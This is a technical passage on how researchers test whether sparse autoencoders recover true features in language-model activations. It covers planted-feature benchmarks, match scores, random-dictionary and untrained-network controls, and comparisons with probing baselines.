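Some obstacles in neuroscience came from the difficulty of recording neurons. Ringach discarded 37 of 107 measurements, mainly to guard against eye movements, because a shift of a thirtieth of a degree is enough to distort the receptive field of a typical cell. Berkes and colleagues recorded with 16 electrodes per ferret, each of which could pick up several cells. In a language model, researchers can record every activation for any input, without noise, and repeat the measurement exactly. They can also save the network throughout training, so they don't have to guess its starting state. They therefore have less excuse for relying on a small or biased sample of latents than neuroscientists have for relying on such a sample of neurons.

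Complete recordings do not reveal the true features, however, because an SAE's codes describe a hypothetical layer behind the recorded activations. Interventions partly compensate for this. Anaesthesia changes both the firing rates and the connections of millions of cells at once, whereas researchers can remove one direction from a language model's activations, leave everything else unchanged and compare the outputs. They can also apply an equally large change in another direction as a control, as Gupta and colleagues did with the weekday circle. But even a precise intervention can support the wrong interpretation if the atom mixes features. For example, the latent for "short" affected spelling because it had absorbed a "starts with S" component.

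## How can a method be tested where the true features are known?

On real activations, researchers can check whether two training runs agree, but not whether either is right. To test a learning algorithm against known features, they pick a dictionary, generate data from it, give the algorithm only the data, and compare the learned atoms with the true ones. Signal processing researchers were already using this recovery test in the early 2000s.

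### The K-SVD test

The 2006 paper that introduced K-SVD contains a typical example. Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein drew a random dictionary of 50 atoms in 20 dimensions and made 1,500 signals from it, each a random combination of three atoms. They tested K-SVD without noise and with white noise, which is equally strong in every direction. The signal-to-noise ratios were 10, 20 and 30 decibels, so the noise had a tenth, a hundredth or a thousandth of the signal's power. K-SVD started from a dictionary made of some of these signals and ran for at most 80 rounds, using orthogonal matching pursuit with three atoms per signal.

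For each true atom d, they found the closest learned atom d̂ and counted a success if

1 − |d·d̂| < 0.01,

which allows an angle of about 8 degrees. They repeated the test 50 times at each noise level and ran two older algorithms on the same data. K-SVD recovered more atoms than one of these, a Bayesian method, although the gap narrowed for a smaller dictionary and more rounds. In a related test with 30 atoms, seven of them in each signal, K-SVD recovered 94% to 100% of the atoms when the ratio was 20 decibels or better.

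These conditions were favourable. The algorithm had the correct number of atoms, both in total and per signal, and the atoms were equally common and occurred independently.

### Scoring a match

The K-SVD test uses the maximum cosine similarity, which compares each true atom with the closest learned atom, so several true atoms may share the same learned atom. In one-to-one matching, each learned atom can be matched only once, and the pairs are chosen to maximize total similarity. A third kind of score compares codes instead of atoms. It may correlate a latent's activations with the true coefficients, or treat the latent as a detector of the feature. Precision is then the share of the latent's activations for which the feature is present, recall is the share of the feature's occurrences that the latent detects, and the F1 score is their harmonic mean.

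Some scores can fail to detect a missing feature. Suppose the true atoms are d1 = (1, 0), d2 = (0, 1) and d3 = (0.6, 0.8), and an algorithm learns d1 twice and d3 once, but not d2.

| Score | Result |
|---|---|
| Best match, averaged over learned atoms | 1.00 |
| Best match, averaged over true atoms | 0.93 |
| One-to-one matching, average | 0.80 |
| True atoms matched one-to-one above 0.99 | 2 of 3 |

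The first score is perfect because every learned atom is correct. The second gives d2 a similarity of 0.8 because d2 overlaps with d3. The one-to-one average is lower, but it comes from a strange pairing, where d2 is matched to the learned copy of d3 and d3 to the spare copy of d1. That pairing has a total similarity of 2.4, compared with 2.0 for the one that matches d1 and d3 correctly. Only the last score shows clearly that one feature is missing.

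One learned atom can count as a match for two true atoms. This hardly matters with a threshold as strict as that of the K-SVD test, because the two true atoms would have to be within about 16 degrees of each other, but it matters a good deal with looser thresholds or with averages.

### Planted features for sparse autoencoders

In 2022 the Conjecture team tested an SAE on a harder version of the problem, in which features were correlated and some were much more common than others. The score was the similarity between each true atom and its closest learned atom, averaged over the true atoms. With the right number of latents, the SAE recovered the features well for penalties λ between about 0.03 and 0.3. Dictionaries up to eight times too large still contained almost all the true atoms, although this score does not count surplus latents as errors. When the penalty was too weak, the SAE could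 reconstruct its inputs well and still learn the wrong atoms.

Accounts differ on how common such tests have since become. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, write that researchers have rarely evaluated SAEs in small controlled settings, despite the close ties between SAEs and dictionary learning. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, write that nearly all work on new SAE designs includes synthetic experiments, but that these are too small and too different from one another to compare.

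Many of them also had only about twice as many features as dimensions. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) planted 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average, and gave four SAE designs the correct size and sparsity. When all features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. The BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none, though they explained about 67% of the variance. When the features' frequencies ranged over more than four orders of magnitude, TopK recovered 43% and the others 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common features. All four explained about 71% of the variance.

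This test is hard even for an L1 solver that knows every atom. For 3,200 random atoms in 100 dimensions, the phase-transition formula puts the limit of L1 recovery at about 16 active atoms, even when codes are non-negative. With 20 active, the solver would often return the wrong code. But the TopK SAE learned the atoms when they were equally common, so those data contained enough information to learn them, and the other three failures must come from the designs or their training.

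Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built a larger benchmark by extending a random model that dictionary-learning researchers had long used. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time. Feature frequencies follow a power law, and 10,880 of the features form trees in which a child can be active only when its parent is, and siblings can't be active together. The recommended SAE has 4,096 latents, because SAEs for language models probably also have fewer latents than the model has features.

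Matryoshka SAEs matched the true features best, with an F1 score of up to about 0.88. Logistic regression, trained with the correct labels on the 4,096 most common features, reached 0.974, so a linear readout can extract information that the SAEs missed. The two averages are not quite comparable, because the SAE's F1 score compares each latent with its best-matching feature and is not lowered by features that have no latent (as in the first row of the table above). The benchmark therefore also reports how many different features the latents match.

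Matching pursuit SAEs had the best reconstruction but matched the true features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reduced the number of dimensions, which makes features overlap more, reconstruction improved and the match worsened. The encoder was evidently using accidental overlaps to fit the inputs with the wrong atoms. This could plausibly explain why matching pursuit SAEs had disappointing results on Gemma-2-2B.

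### A test with no successes

Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, planted 256 features in 64 dimensions, with about eight active at a time, and varied the share that were children, which appear only with a parent. None of 200 ReLU SAEs recovered every feature at a one-to-one similarity of 0.95. Neither did any of 3,300 more trained with a procedure that used less compute, though a third of these had too few latents to succeed. The first 200 reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but the typical feature's best match had a similarity between 0.47 and 0.73, compared with about 0.34 for random atoms. Theory for two nested features predicts that the best dictionary merges them, but no SAE met the criterion for a merged atom either.

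It should have been possible to find the codes, since by the same phase-transition formula, L1 minimisation with the true dictionary should recover codes with about 23 active atoms. The task is much harder for a one-pass encoder. If it used the true atoms as its weights, about eight absent features would typically have inner products above 1, the strength of the weakest active feature, so no threshold could separate absent features from active ones. Plascencia leaves open whether the encoder caused the failure.

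The learned codes were also far from sparse. Between 23% and 48% of latents were active on an average input, compared with 2–3% of the true features. An SAE that uses so many latents at once can reconstruct 64 dimensions with almost any atoms. The strongest penalty tested, 0.01, was below the range that had worked for the Conjecture team, although the two loss functions may be scaled differently. A stronger penalty might not help, since the match to the true features was already worse at 0.01 than at 0.003. The result shows that an SAE can reconstruct its inputs well without finding the true features, but it is weak evidence about designs that enforce sparsity directly.

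### Checking the indirect scores

Researchers can also use planted features to check the scores they use on language models. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench data and compared three such scores with the one-to-one match.

Sparse probing trains a classifier on a few latents. Its accuracy ranked the SAEs in much the same order as the true match, with a rank correlation of up to 0.87. On single features, though, almost every SAE scored above 0.99 when the classifier could use 16 latents, while the true match ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Sparse probing is therefore better for identifying a bad SAE than for choosing between two decent ones.

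The other two scores did worse. Targeted probe perturbation switches off the latents most important for one class and checks whether this leaves classifiers for related classes unaffected. At its standard setting, its correlation with the true match was close to zero (−0.03). Spurious correlation removal measures how much a biased classifier improves when the latents linked to the bias are switched off. In Chanin's test, 11 of the 35 trained SAEs scored higher on it than a perfect SAE built from the true features.

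### Known contents in a trained network

Synthetic vectors lack whatever structure a network creates during training. Board games offer a compromise, because a network trained on lists of moves has to keep track of the board, and researchers know what is on it. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, trained over 500 SAEs each on a chess model and an Othello model. They defined a property for every combination of piece and square, such as a white knight on f3, which gives 768 for chess and 128 for Othello.

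The first score, coverage, is the F1 score of the best latent for each property, averaged over properties. The second, board reconstruction, uses only latents that indicate a property with at least 95% precision. It predicts a property whenever any of that property's latents is active, then computes the F1 score for the whole board. The table shows the best result of each kind.

| Method | Chess: coverage | Chess: reconstruction | Othello: coverage | Othello: reconstruction |
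|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on an untrained network | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE on the trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear readouts trained with labels | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The untrained network serves as a control, showing that the SAEs found the board in what the network had learned and not just in the lists of moves. The difference between coverage and reconstruction suggests that many latents detect a piece only in certain positions, so several together cover what no single latent does.

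Low coverage is harder to interpret because, although the linear readouts show that the properties are present as directions, the network may compute with other features, such as common arrangements of pieces. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the list of properties using their own knowledge of the games.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, chose features that a model is known to use. They studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "When Anna and Tom arrived, Tom gave the keys to". Earlier work had traced the mechanism and found that it depends on three attributes, the two names and their order. For each value of an attribute, such as Anna being the recipient, they computed a vector by averaging the activations over all sentences with that value and subtracting the overall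 average. Adding the vectors for a sentence's three attributes to the overall average approximates its activation.

SAEs can be judged against this supervised dictionary. One test replaces activations with their reconstructions and measures how much of the model's preference for the correct name remains. Another edits one attribute, for example by replacing the vector for one name with the vector for another. Edits made with Gated and TopK SAEs trained on these sentences were about as effective as edits made with the supervised dictionary. This comparison is fairer than counting matching directions because it doesn't require an SAE to use the same directions as the dictionary. But it needs a task whose mechanism researchers already understand, and SAEs trained on only one type of sentence have an easier problem than SAEs trained on general text.

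### Choosing what to plant

In a test with planted features, the way the researcher generates the features can determine which method does better. Xiao and Wilson (2026), in *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, planted 16 features in eight dimensions and stretched some directions up to 100 times as much as others, as the last layer of a network might. They then compared SAEs trained on the stretched data with SAEs trained after undoing the stretch. When the features were sparse combinations of fixed atoms before the stretch, undoing it raised the average match from 0.50 to 0.84. When they were sparse combinations of fixed atoms after the stretch, undoing it lowered the average match from 0.84 to 0.48. Nobody knows which case is closer to a real network.

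Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe their benchmark as a lower bound, since an SAE that fails when features really are linear is unlikely to work on a language model. This holds only if the synthetic problem is no harder than the real one in other respects, such as the number of active features per dimension. Success on synthetic data is weaker evidence than failure. Conjecture's first SAE passed its toy test, but its results on a small language model were so different that the team planned to change the toy data until it resembled the real data. This is a sensible way to design a generator, although several generators may fit the real data equally well.

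The tests so far depart from the ideal conditions to different degrees.

| Test | Unequal frequencies | Correlated features | Hierarchy | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-SVD | no | no | no | white |
| Conjecture | yes | yes | no | none |
| Korznikov and colleagues | in one of two settings | no | no | none |
| Plascencia | only for children | only parent and child | pairs | none |
| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | yes | yes | trees | features without latents |

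Unequal feature frequencies had the largest measured effect, cutting the TopK SAE's recovery from 99.9% to 43%. Stronger correlations in SynthSAEBench mostly improved reconstruction but slightly lowered the F1 score, so reconstruction error would again be a misleading measure. Barin-Pacela and colleagues also changed which features occur together between training and testing. Varying one condition at a time makes its effect easier to isolate. In Plascencia's data, child features were active on one input in 1,024 and other features on one in 32, so the effect of hierarchy cannot be separated from that of rarity.

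None of these tests includes continuous features, such as the circle of weekdays. One-to-one matching would not suit continuous features, because a circle has no single correct set of atoms. A better fit would be Bhalla and colleagues' measure of how well small sets of latents reconstruct a manifold.

White noise is also a poor substitute for the structured errors that SAEs leave on real activations. SynthSAEBench produces errors of this kind because it has 12,288 more features than the SAE has latents. Researchers could come closer to real conditions by recording an SAE's reconstruction errors on a language model's activations and adding them to the synthetic data.

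## Do learned features beat random ones, and do they help with tasks?

Researchers don't know the true atoms behind real activations, so they can't check an SAE's atoms against them. They can, however, replace the SAE's atoms, its encoder or the language model with a random version and repeat the usual tests. If the scores hardly change, they were not evidence of learning. Researchers can also test whether latents work better than simpler tools on practical tasks. Computer vision researchers made both comparisons in 2011, when sparse coding was among the best methods for recognising objects in images.

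### Random dictionaries in computer vision

In *The Importance of Encoding Versus Training with Sparse Coding and Vector Quantization*, Coates and Ng (2011) asked whether sparse coding worked well because of its dictionary or because of how it computed codes. They built dictionaries by several methods and combined each with several encoders. They mainly used CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten categories. Each dictionary had 1,600 atoms for whitened patches of 6 × 6 colour pixels (108 numbers). They averaged the codes over each quarter of an image and gave the averages to a linear classifier.

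Two of the dictionaries were not learned, one made of random noise and the other of patches picked at random from the training images. The simplest encoder, the soft threshold, computed max(0, d·x − α) for each atom d and its negative, −d, using the same α for all of them. This is an SAE encoder with tied weights and a shared bias. The table gives cross-validation accuracy in per cent.

| Dictionary | Sparse coding as encoder | Soft threshold | Matching pursuit, one atom |
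|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 74.0 | 73.2 | 65.8 |
| Random patches | 76.6 | 78.1 | 70.1 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 76.5 | 76.7 | 68.8 |
| Sparse coding | 78.5 | 78.5 | 70.8 |
| Matching pursuit, ten atoms | 79.0 | 79.4 | 70.7 |

On the test images, random patches with a soft threshold did about as well as sparse coding for both dictionary and codes, with 79.1% accuracy against 78.8%, a difference of 30 images in 10,000. The choice of encoder mattered more than the choice of dictionary. With the dictionary in the last row, replacing one-atom matching pursuit with the soft threshold added 8.7 points. With sparse coding as the encoder, all the dictionaries except noise were within 2.5 points of one another. The sparse autoencoder, which used sigmoid units instead of ReLUs, learned atoms that did no better than random patches with any of these encoders.

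A dictionary of noise did worse than one of random patches. It trailed the sparse coding dictionary by about five points on CIFAR-10 and Caltech-101, but the difference almost vanished on NORB. With sparse coding as the encoder, noise reached 93.8% on NORB, learned atoms 94.1% and random patches 95.0%. Coates and Ng concluded that the atoms only have to cover roughly the region where the data lie, which random patches do automatically because they are data. They expected learning to matter more for small dictionaries.

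In the same year, Rigamonti, Brown and Lepetit asked in *Are Sparse Representations Really Relevant for Image Classification?* whether the codes need to be sparse at all. They learned filters with a version of Olshausen and Field's algorithm, then extracted image features with L1 minimisation, matching pursuit, or plain convolution, which takes the inner product of each filter with every position in the image. Convolution did at least as well as the two sparse methods on CIFAR-10 and Caltech-101, and accuracy fell as the codes became sparser.

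They then added noise to the images. With very weak Gaussian noise, convolution reached 69.4%, compared with 67.1% for L1 codes in which 58% of the coefficients were non-zero and 54.4% for codes with 11%. With strong Gaussian noise, the best sparse codes reached 63.5% and convolution 60.3%. When they drew random lines across the images, sparse codes again did worse than convolution, because the optimisation used its coefficients to describe the lines. Sparse coding removes noise that a few atoms can't describe well, so it doesn't remove lines, which they can.

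Sparsity did help Rigamonti and colleagues learn the filters. Learned filters beat random ones even with plain convolution. This is compatible with the success of random patches, because the random filters that Rigamonti and colleagues tested were noise, and they used only 49 of them. Matching pursuit gave much lower accuracy than L1 minimisation at the same sparsity and a similar reconstruction error, so reconstruction error was a poor guide to accuracy.

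### Why a classifier does not need the right atoms

A good classification score can be almost independent of the atoms. A linear classifier on the data computes w·x for some weights w. If x ≈ Dz, then

w·x ≈ w·(Dz) = (Dᵀw)·z,

so a linear classifier on the code, with weights Dᵀw, gives nearly the same answer. Any dictionary that reconstructs the data well therefore supports every linear classifier that the data support, whether or not its atoms are the true features.

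For example, suppose the true features are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the learned atoms are (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, with coefficients c1 and c2. Neither atom matches a true feature, but the strength of the first feature equals (c1 + c2)/√2, so a classifier that uses both coefficients detects it perfectly.

Restricting the classifier to one latent makes the test stricter. The coefficient c1 alone is the same for an input with only the first feature as for one with only the second. However, an SAE has tens of thousands of latents, and the best of them may do fairly well by luck. Among 73,728 random directions in 2,304 dimensions, the one closest to a given concept direction has a cosine similarity of about 0.09 with it. If activations vary equally in all directions and the concept shifts them by ten standard deviations, the concept direction separates the two classes almost perfectly. The best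 random direction separates them by 0.9 standard deviations, for an accuracy of about 67%. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so this figure is only a guide to how large the effect of selection can be.

### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues brought the random-dictionary control to SAEs in 2026. They cite neither of the 2011 papers, so they rediscovered it after 15 years. Besides the planted-feature tests described in the previous section, they trained SAEs on 500 million tokens of activations from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, along with three handicapped versions:

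- The frozen decoder has random atoms that never change, while the encoder learns.
- The frozen encoder has random weights, while its thresholds and the atoms learn.
- The soft-frozen decoder has atoms that may move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting directions.

The researchers' random directions were always noise, drawn either uniformly or from a normal distribution with the covariance of real activations. They never used sampled activations as atoms, which would have been the counterpart of random patches.

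Two of their tests come from SAEBench, a public collection of SAE tests from late 2024. Sparse probing here uses one or five latents to predict concepts such as a person's profession or the language of a text. Causal editing swaps some latents between two words, such as "Paris" and "Tokyo", to change one attribute, such as the country, without changing others. Its score averages the success rates for changing the chosen attribute and preserving the rest. The results below are for a BatchTopK SAE on layer 12 of Gemma, with 160 active latents.

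| SAE | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder (covariance-matched) | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |

Korznikov and colleagues describe the handicapped SAEs as matching the fully trained ones, with scores of 0.69 against 0.72 for probing, 0.73 against 0.72 for editing and 0.87 against 0.90 for automatic explanations. These figures use whichever handicapped version did best on each test, and no single version did well on all of them. Across both models and three layers, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for one-latent probing and 20 of 30 for editing.

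In both tests, a method can score about 0.5 without doing anything useful. Guessing gives 0.5 in the probing test. In the editing test, an edit that changes nothing fails completely at one half of the task and succeeds at the other, so it also scores about 0.5. Measured from 0.5, the frozen decoder's gain in editing was only about a quarter of the trained SAE's. On layer 19 of Gemma, the trained SAE itself scored just 0.512, so we can learn little about either from its tie with the random versions there.

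The SAE with a frozen decoder also relies on training in the probing test, because probing uses only the latents' activations, which its trained encoder produces. The SAE with a frozen encoder is therefore the better control for this test. It kept about 60% of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing, and about 30% of its latents had explanation scores above 0.7.

Only the soft-frozen decoder matched the trained SAE in editing, and it can still learn a lot. Its atoms must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to their starting directions, which lets them turn by up to 37 degrees. An atom that starts at a right angle to a feature can therefore reach a similarity of 0.6 with it, far above the chance level of 0.09. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that such an atom has practically no chance of reaching 0.8 with a given feature, but that does not make the atom random. Their stricter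 version, which requires a similarity of at least 0.95 to the starting direction, is more informative. Such an atom can then reach a similarity of only 0.31 with the feature, yet the editing score was still 0.681, so the editing test evidently does not require accurate atoms.

### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

Another control keeps the SAE and randomises the language model. Bricken and colleagues did this in 2023 with a one-layer model and found that latents from the trained network were easier to explain than those from the randomised one. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, extended the comparison to Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK SAEs on each trained model, on the same model before training, and on copies whose weights they replaced with noise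 of the same mean and variance. Only some copies kept the trained word embeddings. As a further control, they fed the trained model a new random vector for every token, so even two occurrences of the same word got unrelated vectors.

A language model wrote an explanation for each of 100 latents per SAE, then used it to judge whether marked tokens in a text activated that latent. The score was the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, with 0.5 being chance. In the largest model, the curves for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control with random inputs was near chance. The trained version had a larger advantage in the smallest models.

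Even a random network gives each token a consistent starting vector, and its layers pass much of that information on, so an SAE can find latents for single words. One latent from an untrained network responded to "trainers", and another to "papers". These latents describe the network's activations correctly and are very easy to explain, but they don't reflect anything the network learned.

Heap and colleagues found that they could distinguish trained models from randomised ones by the entropy of each latent's activity over different tokens, which is low if only one or two tokens activate the latent. In the trained models, the entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract features. In the randomised models, it was generally lower and did not show this rise. Only the trained models had latents that responded to many different tokens and still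 had accurate explanations.

On Pythia-1B, SAEs with only twice as many latents as dimensions and four active at a time also got about the same explanation scores as the standard SAEs, even though they reconstructed the activations much worse.

Untrained networks are easier to tell apart from trained ones when the test concerns something the input does not show directly. In Karvonen and colleagues' chess experiments, SAEs on an untrained network did far worse than those on a trained one. The position of a knight depends on the whole sequence of moves, so a latent for the latest move is not enough to determine it. Heap and colleagues point out that board games differ from language, where a useful concept often corresponds to a rare word. A harder test for language would use concepts that depend on context, such as whether a speaker is being sarcastic, and exclude texts in which a single word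 gives the answer.

### Are activations sparser than control data?

Sparse coding returns sparse codes for almost any data, so researchers also need to check whether activations have more sparse structure than data without features. Deng, Tao and Benton (2023), in *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*, designed two measures for this. One divides the average L1 norm of the codes by the average size of their largest coefficient:

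S = (average of ‖z‖₁) / (average of max z).

If every input has k active features of equal strength, S equals k. Weak coefficients add little to S, but each adds 1 to a count of active atoms. The other measure, the normalised loss, replaces the L1 norm with the whole sparse coding loss divided by λ, so it also penalises reconstruction error.

On synthetic data with 1,024 features in 256 dimensions, both measures tracked the true sparsity up to about 20, then levelled off. They also separated sparse data from three kinds of control data: a normal distribution, a heavy-tailed distribution with no preferred directions, and vectors of random signs. Of the two more obvious measures, the count of active atoms did not reliably distinguish sparse data from the heavy-tailed data, and the unnormalised loss did not reliably distinguish it from the normal data.

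Deng and colleagues then applied the normalised loss to word embeddings from several families of small language models. All the embeddings were much sparser by this measure than a standard normal distribution. In four BERT models, every layer appeared sparse, and the first and last were the sparsest.

The control data vary equally in every direction, so they did not match the embeddings closely. Suppose normally distributed data in 768 dimensions vary in only 20 directions. A dictionary with two opposite atoms for each direction can code every data vector exactly with 20 active atoms, and S is then about 7. For data that vary equally in all 768 directions, the same kind of dictionary gives an S of about 180. Data with no sparse features can therefore appear very sparse compared with this control. A better control would be normally distributed data with the same covariance as the embeddings,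 because any remaining difference would have to come from structure beyond pairwise correlations. Vision scientists already had a control of this kind in 1996, which was noise with the frequency content of natural images.

Heap and colleagues made a similar check with normally distributed data of the same mean and variance. SAEs could represent GloVe word vectors more sparsely than this control at equal accuracy, but the advantage was smaller than for synthetic data with planted features. They also passed data with planted features and normally distributed data through a small random network. The two outputs were almost equally easy to code sparsely, so a network's architecture can make activations look sparse even when the input is not.

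### Do latents help to detect known concepts?

If SAEs find the features a model uses, their latents should make concepts easier to detect in the model's activations. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or a headline appeared on the front page. They used Gemma-2-9B's activations at the last token of each text. For the SAE probes, they trained a logistic regression on the 16 or 128 latents that differed most between the two classes. The controls used the raw activations, with logistic regression, principal components and three more flexible classifiers.

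A method that is usually worse may still be worth having if it is sometimes the best, so besides comparing average scores, they imagined a researcher who tries every available method, picks the best one on validation data and applies it to new data. If SAE probes help, adding them to the options should raise the final AUC. The researcher would have picked an SAE probe in 14 of the 113 tasks, but the average AUC fell slightly.

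SAE probes brought no average improvement when Kantamneni and colleagues reduced the training data to as few as two examples, made one class rare or flipped some of the labels. SAEs might have been more useful in these harder conditions because a small set of meaningful latents could prevent a classifier from learning accidental patterns. SAE probes also generalised worse than logistic regression when the test texts differed from the training texts. One latent detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English, but only 0.64 after translation into French, because it did not respond to the French phrase.

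An earlier study by Trenton Bricken and colleagues found a small advantage for SAE probes on one dataset. It took the maximum of each latent's activations over all tokens, and did the same for the raw activations. The maximum makes sense for latents but not for raw activations, whose individual entries rarely mean anything. In Kantamneni and colleagues' tests, SAE probes were best on 2.2% of datasets when all methods used the last token. Taking the maximum for the latents raised this to 19.6%. Combining the raw activations with learned token weights, a better method, lowered it to 8.7%, so more than half of the apparent success had come from a weak control.

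These results partly differ from the older ones. Coates and Ng found that sparse coding was clearly better than the soft threshold when labels were scarce. With a learned dictionary and 30 labelled images per category on Caltech-101, sparse coding reached 72.6% accuracy and the soft threshold reached 67.7%. But that advantage came from solving an optimisation problem for each input, and an SAE encoder is much closer to the soft threshold. Computing codes for language model activations by per-input optimisation, then testing them with very few labels, would show whether the advantage carries over. Barin-Pacela and colleagues compared classical dictionary learning with SAEs but did not vary the number of labels.

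Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2025 with AxBench, a benchmark covering 500 concepts. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) report in *Position* that four simpler methods, including logistic regression and asking a language model directly, detected the concepts better than SAEs. AxBench also tested steering, which here means making a model's answers include a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, while remaining fluent and relevant. Prompting and fine-tuning both steered better than raising the value of an SAE latent.

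In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published its own negative results on practical tasks and announced that it would make SAE research a lower priority. The team had released Gemma Scope, the collection of SAEs that Kantamneni and colleagues used, the year before, and two of its members worked on both reports. The negative results don't show that SAEs recover no features, because even a perfect list of features might not improve a classifier. The raw activations already contain all the information in an encoder's output, and with enough labelled examples a linear probe can find the relevant direction by itself. Kantamneni and colleagues also acknowledge that the true features might give only a mild advantage.

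### Finding concepts that nobody specified

The main reply to the negative results is that they come from the wrong kind of task. Peng and colleagues distinguish between acting on known concepts and discovering unknown ones. In detection and steering, the researcher names the concept beforehand, and many methods can use that information. In discovery, the researcher wants candidate answers to a question such as "Which properties of a headline predict how many people click on it?" A linear probe cannot produce these because it needs labels for a concept already chosen.

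Their examples of success include a method that finds such properties with SAEs trained on a particular collection of texts. The latents it found included ones for protests, direct requests and economic inequality in news headlines, and one for criticism of Congress for inaction in US congressional speeches. Another example is work at Anthropic that traces which concepts a model represents while it adds numbers or plans the second line of a poem.

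These uses need different evidence. To check whether a property of headlines predicts clicks, researchers can have people or a language model label new headlines for that property and compare the labels with clicks. This test works even if the latent that suggested the property was not a true feature of the model it came from, or if that model had learned nothing. A claim about how a model adds numbers is about the model itself, so testing it requires interventions and a comparison with untrained networks.

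Discovery with learned features should also be compared with other ways of producing candidate concepts, such as clustering the texts or asking a language model to compare two groups of them. Kantamneni and colleagues made two discoveries that show both the promise and the difficulty of using latents this way. On a dataset for distinguishing human from AI-written texts, a latent for punctuation achieved an AUC of 0.82, which led them to notice that the AI texts more often ended in a full stop. Another latent's predictions differed from many labels in CoLA, a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, and many of those labels turned out to be wrong. A majority vote of three language models judged 25% of the labels wrong.

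In both cases, the researchers later found that logistic regression on the raw activations could have led them to the same discovery. They had looked at the SAE first, partly because public tools already show which texts activate each latent. That makes the SAE convenient but doesn't show that it was necessary. On the sentences that CoLA had mislabelled, however, the single latent was more accurate than logistic regression, which was trained on the faulty labels. An SAE is trained without labels, so wrong labels can only affect which latent someone chooses.

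### A poor dictionary or a poor test?

When a random version does as well as a trained SAE, either the SAE has learned little or the test cannot detect what it learned. Korznikov and colleagues favour the second interpretation and present their results as a criticism of current evaluations, not of SAEs as such. Heap and colleagues' results support this interpretation for explanation scores, because the latents of trained and random networks differed in token entropy and the scores did not reflect that difference.

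Running the test on a dictionary known to be right can separate the two explanations. Chanin's experiments with planted features did this for some SAEBench scores, which proved unreliable for choosing between decent SAEs. On a useful test, the random version should score near the bottom of the range and the perfect dictionary near the top. Without those two scores, readers can't judge whether a difference of 0.03 is small.

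### A ladder of controls

Each control rules out a different explanation for a good score, so the right one depends on the claim.

| Control | What beating it would show | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Noise as atoms or encoder weights | The score depends on learned directions | Trained SAEs usually win, sometimes narrowly (Korznikov and colleagues) |
| Data samples as atoms | Learning adds something to covering the data | About equal in image classification (Coates and Ng) |
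| Untrained network | The latents depend on what the network learned | Explanation scores overlap in a large model (Heap and colleagues); scores for chess positions do not |
| Principal components | The latents capture more than the directions of greatest variance | SAE latents were easier to explain, least clearly in the last layer (Cunningham and colleagues) |
| Raw activations | The latents help with the task | SAE probes usually lose (Kantamneni and colleagues) |

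A claim that a latent is a feature of the model should pass at least the first four tests. A claim that an SAE is useful for detection needs to pass the last test but may not need to pass the others, since a good detector is useful regardless of how its atoms were obtained.

None of the SAE comparisons above used data samples as atoms, although in 2011 these were a much stronger control than noise. Researchers could run this control by filling the decoder with randomly chosen activations, subtracting the average activation, scaling each atom to length 1 and training only the encoder. The existing results suggest that it would be harder to beat than noise. Giving the noise atoms the covariance of real activations raised the frozen decoder's explained variance on layer 12 of Gemma from 0.430 to 0.570, and sampled activations would also share whatever structure the covariance doesn't capture.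 They would sometimes contain a rare feature, which noise in 2,304 dimensions almost never resembles.
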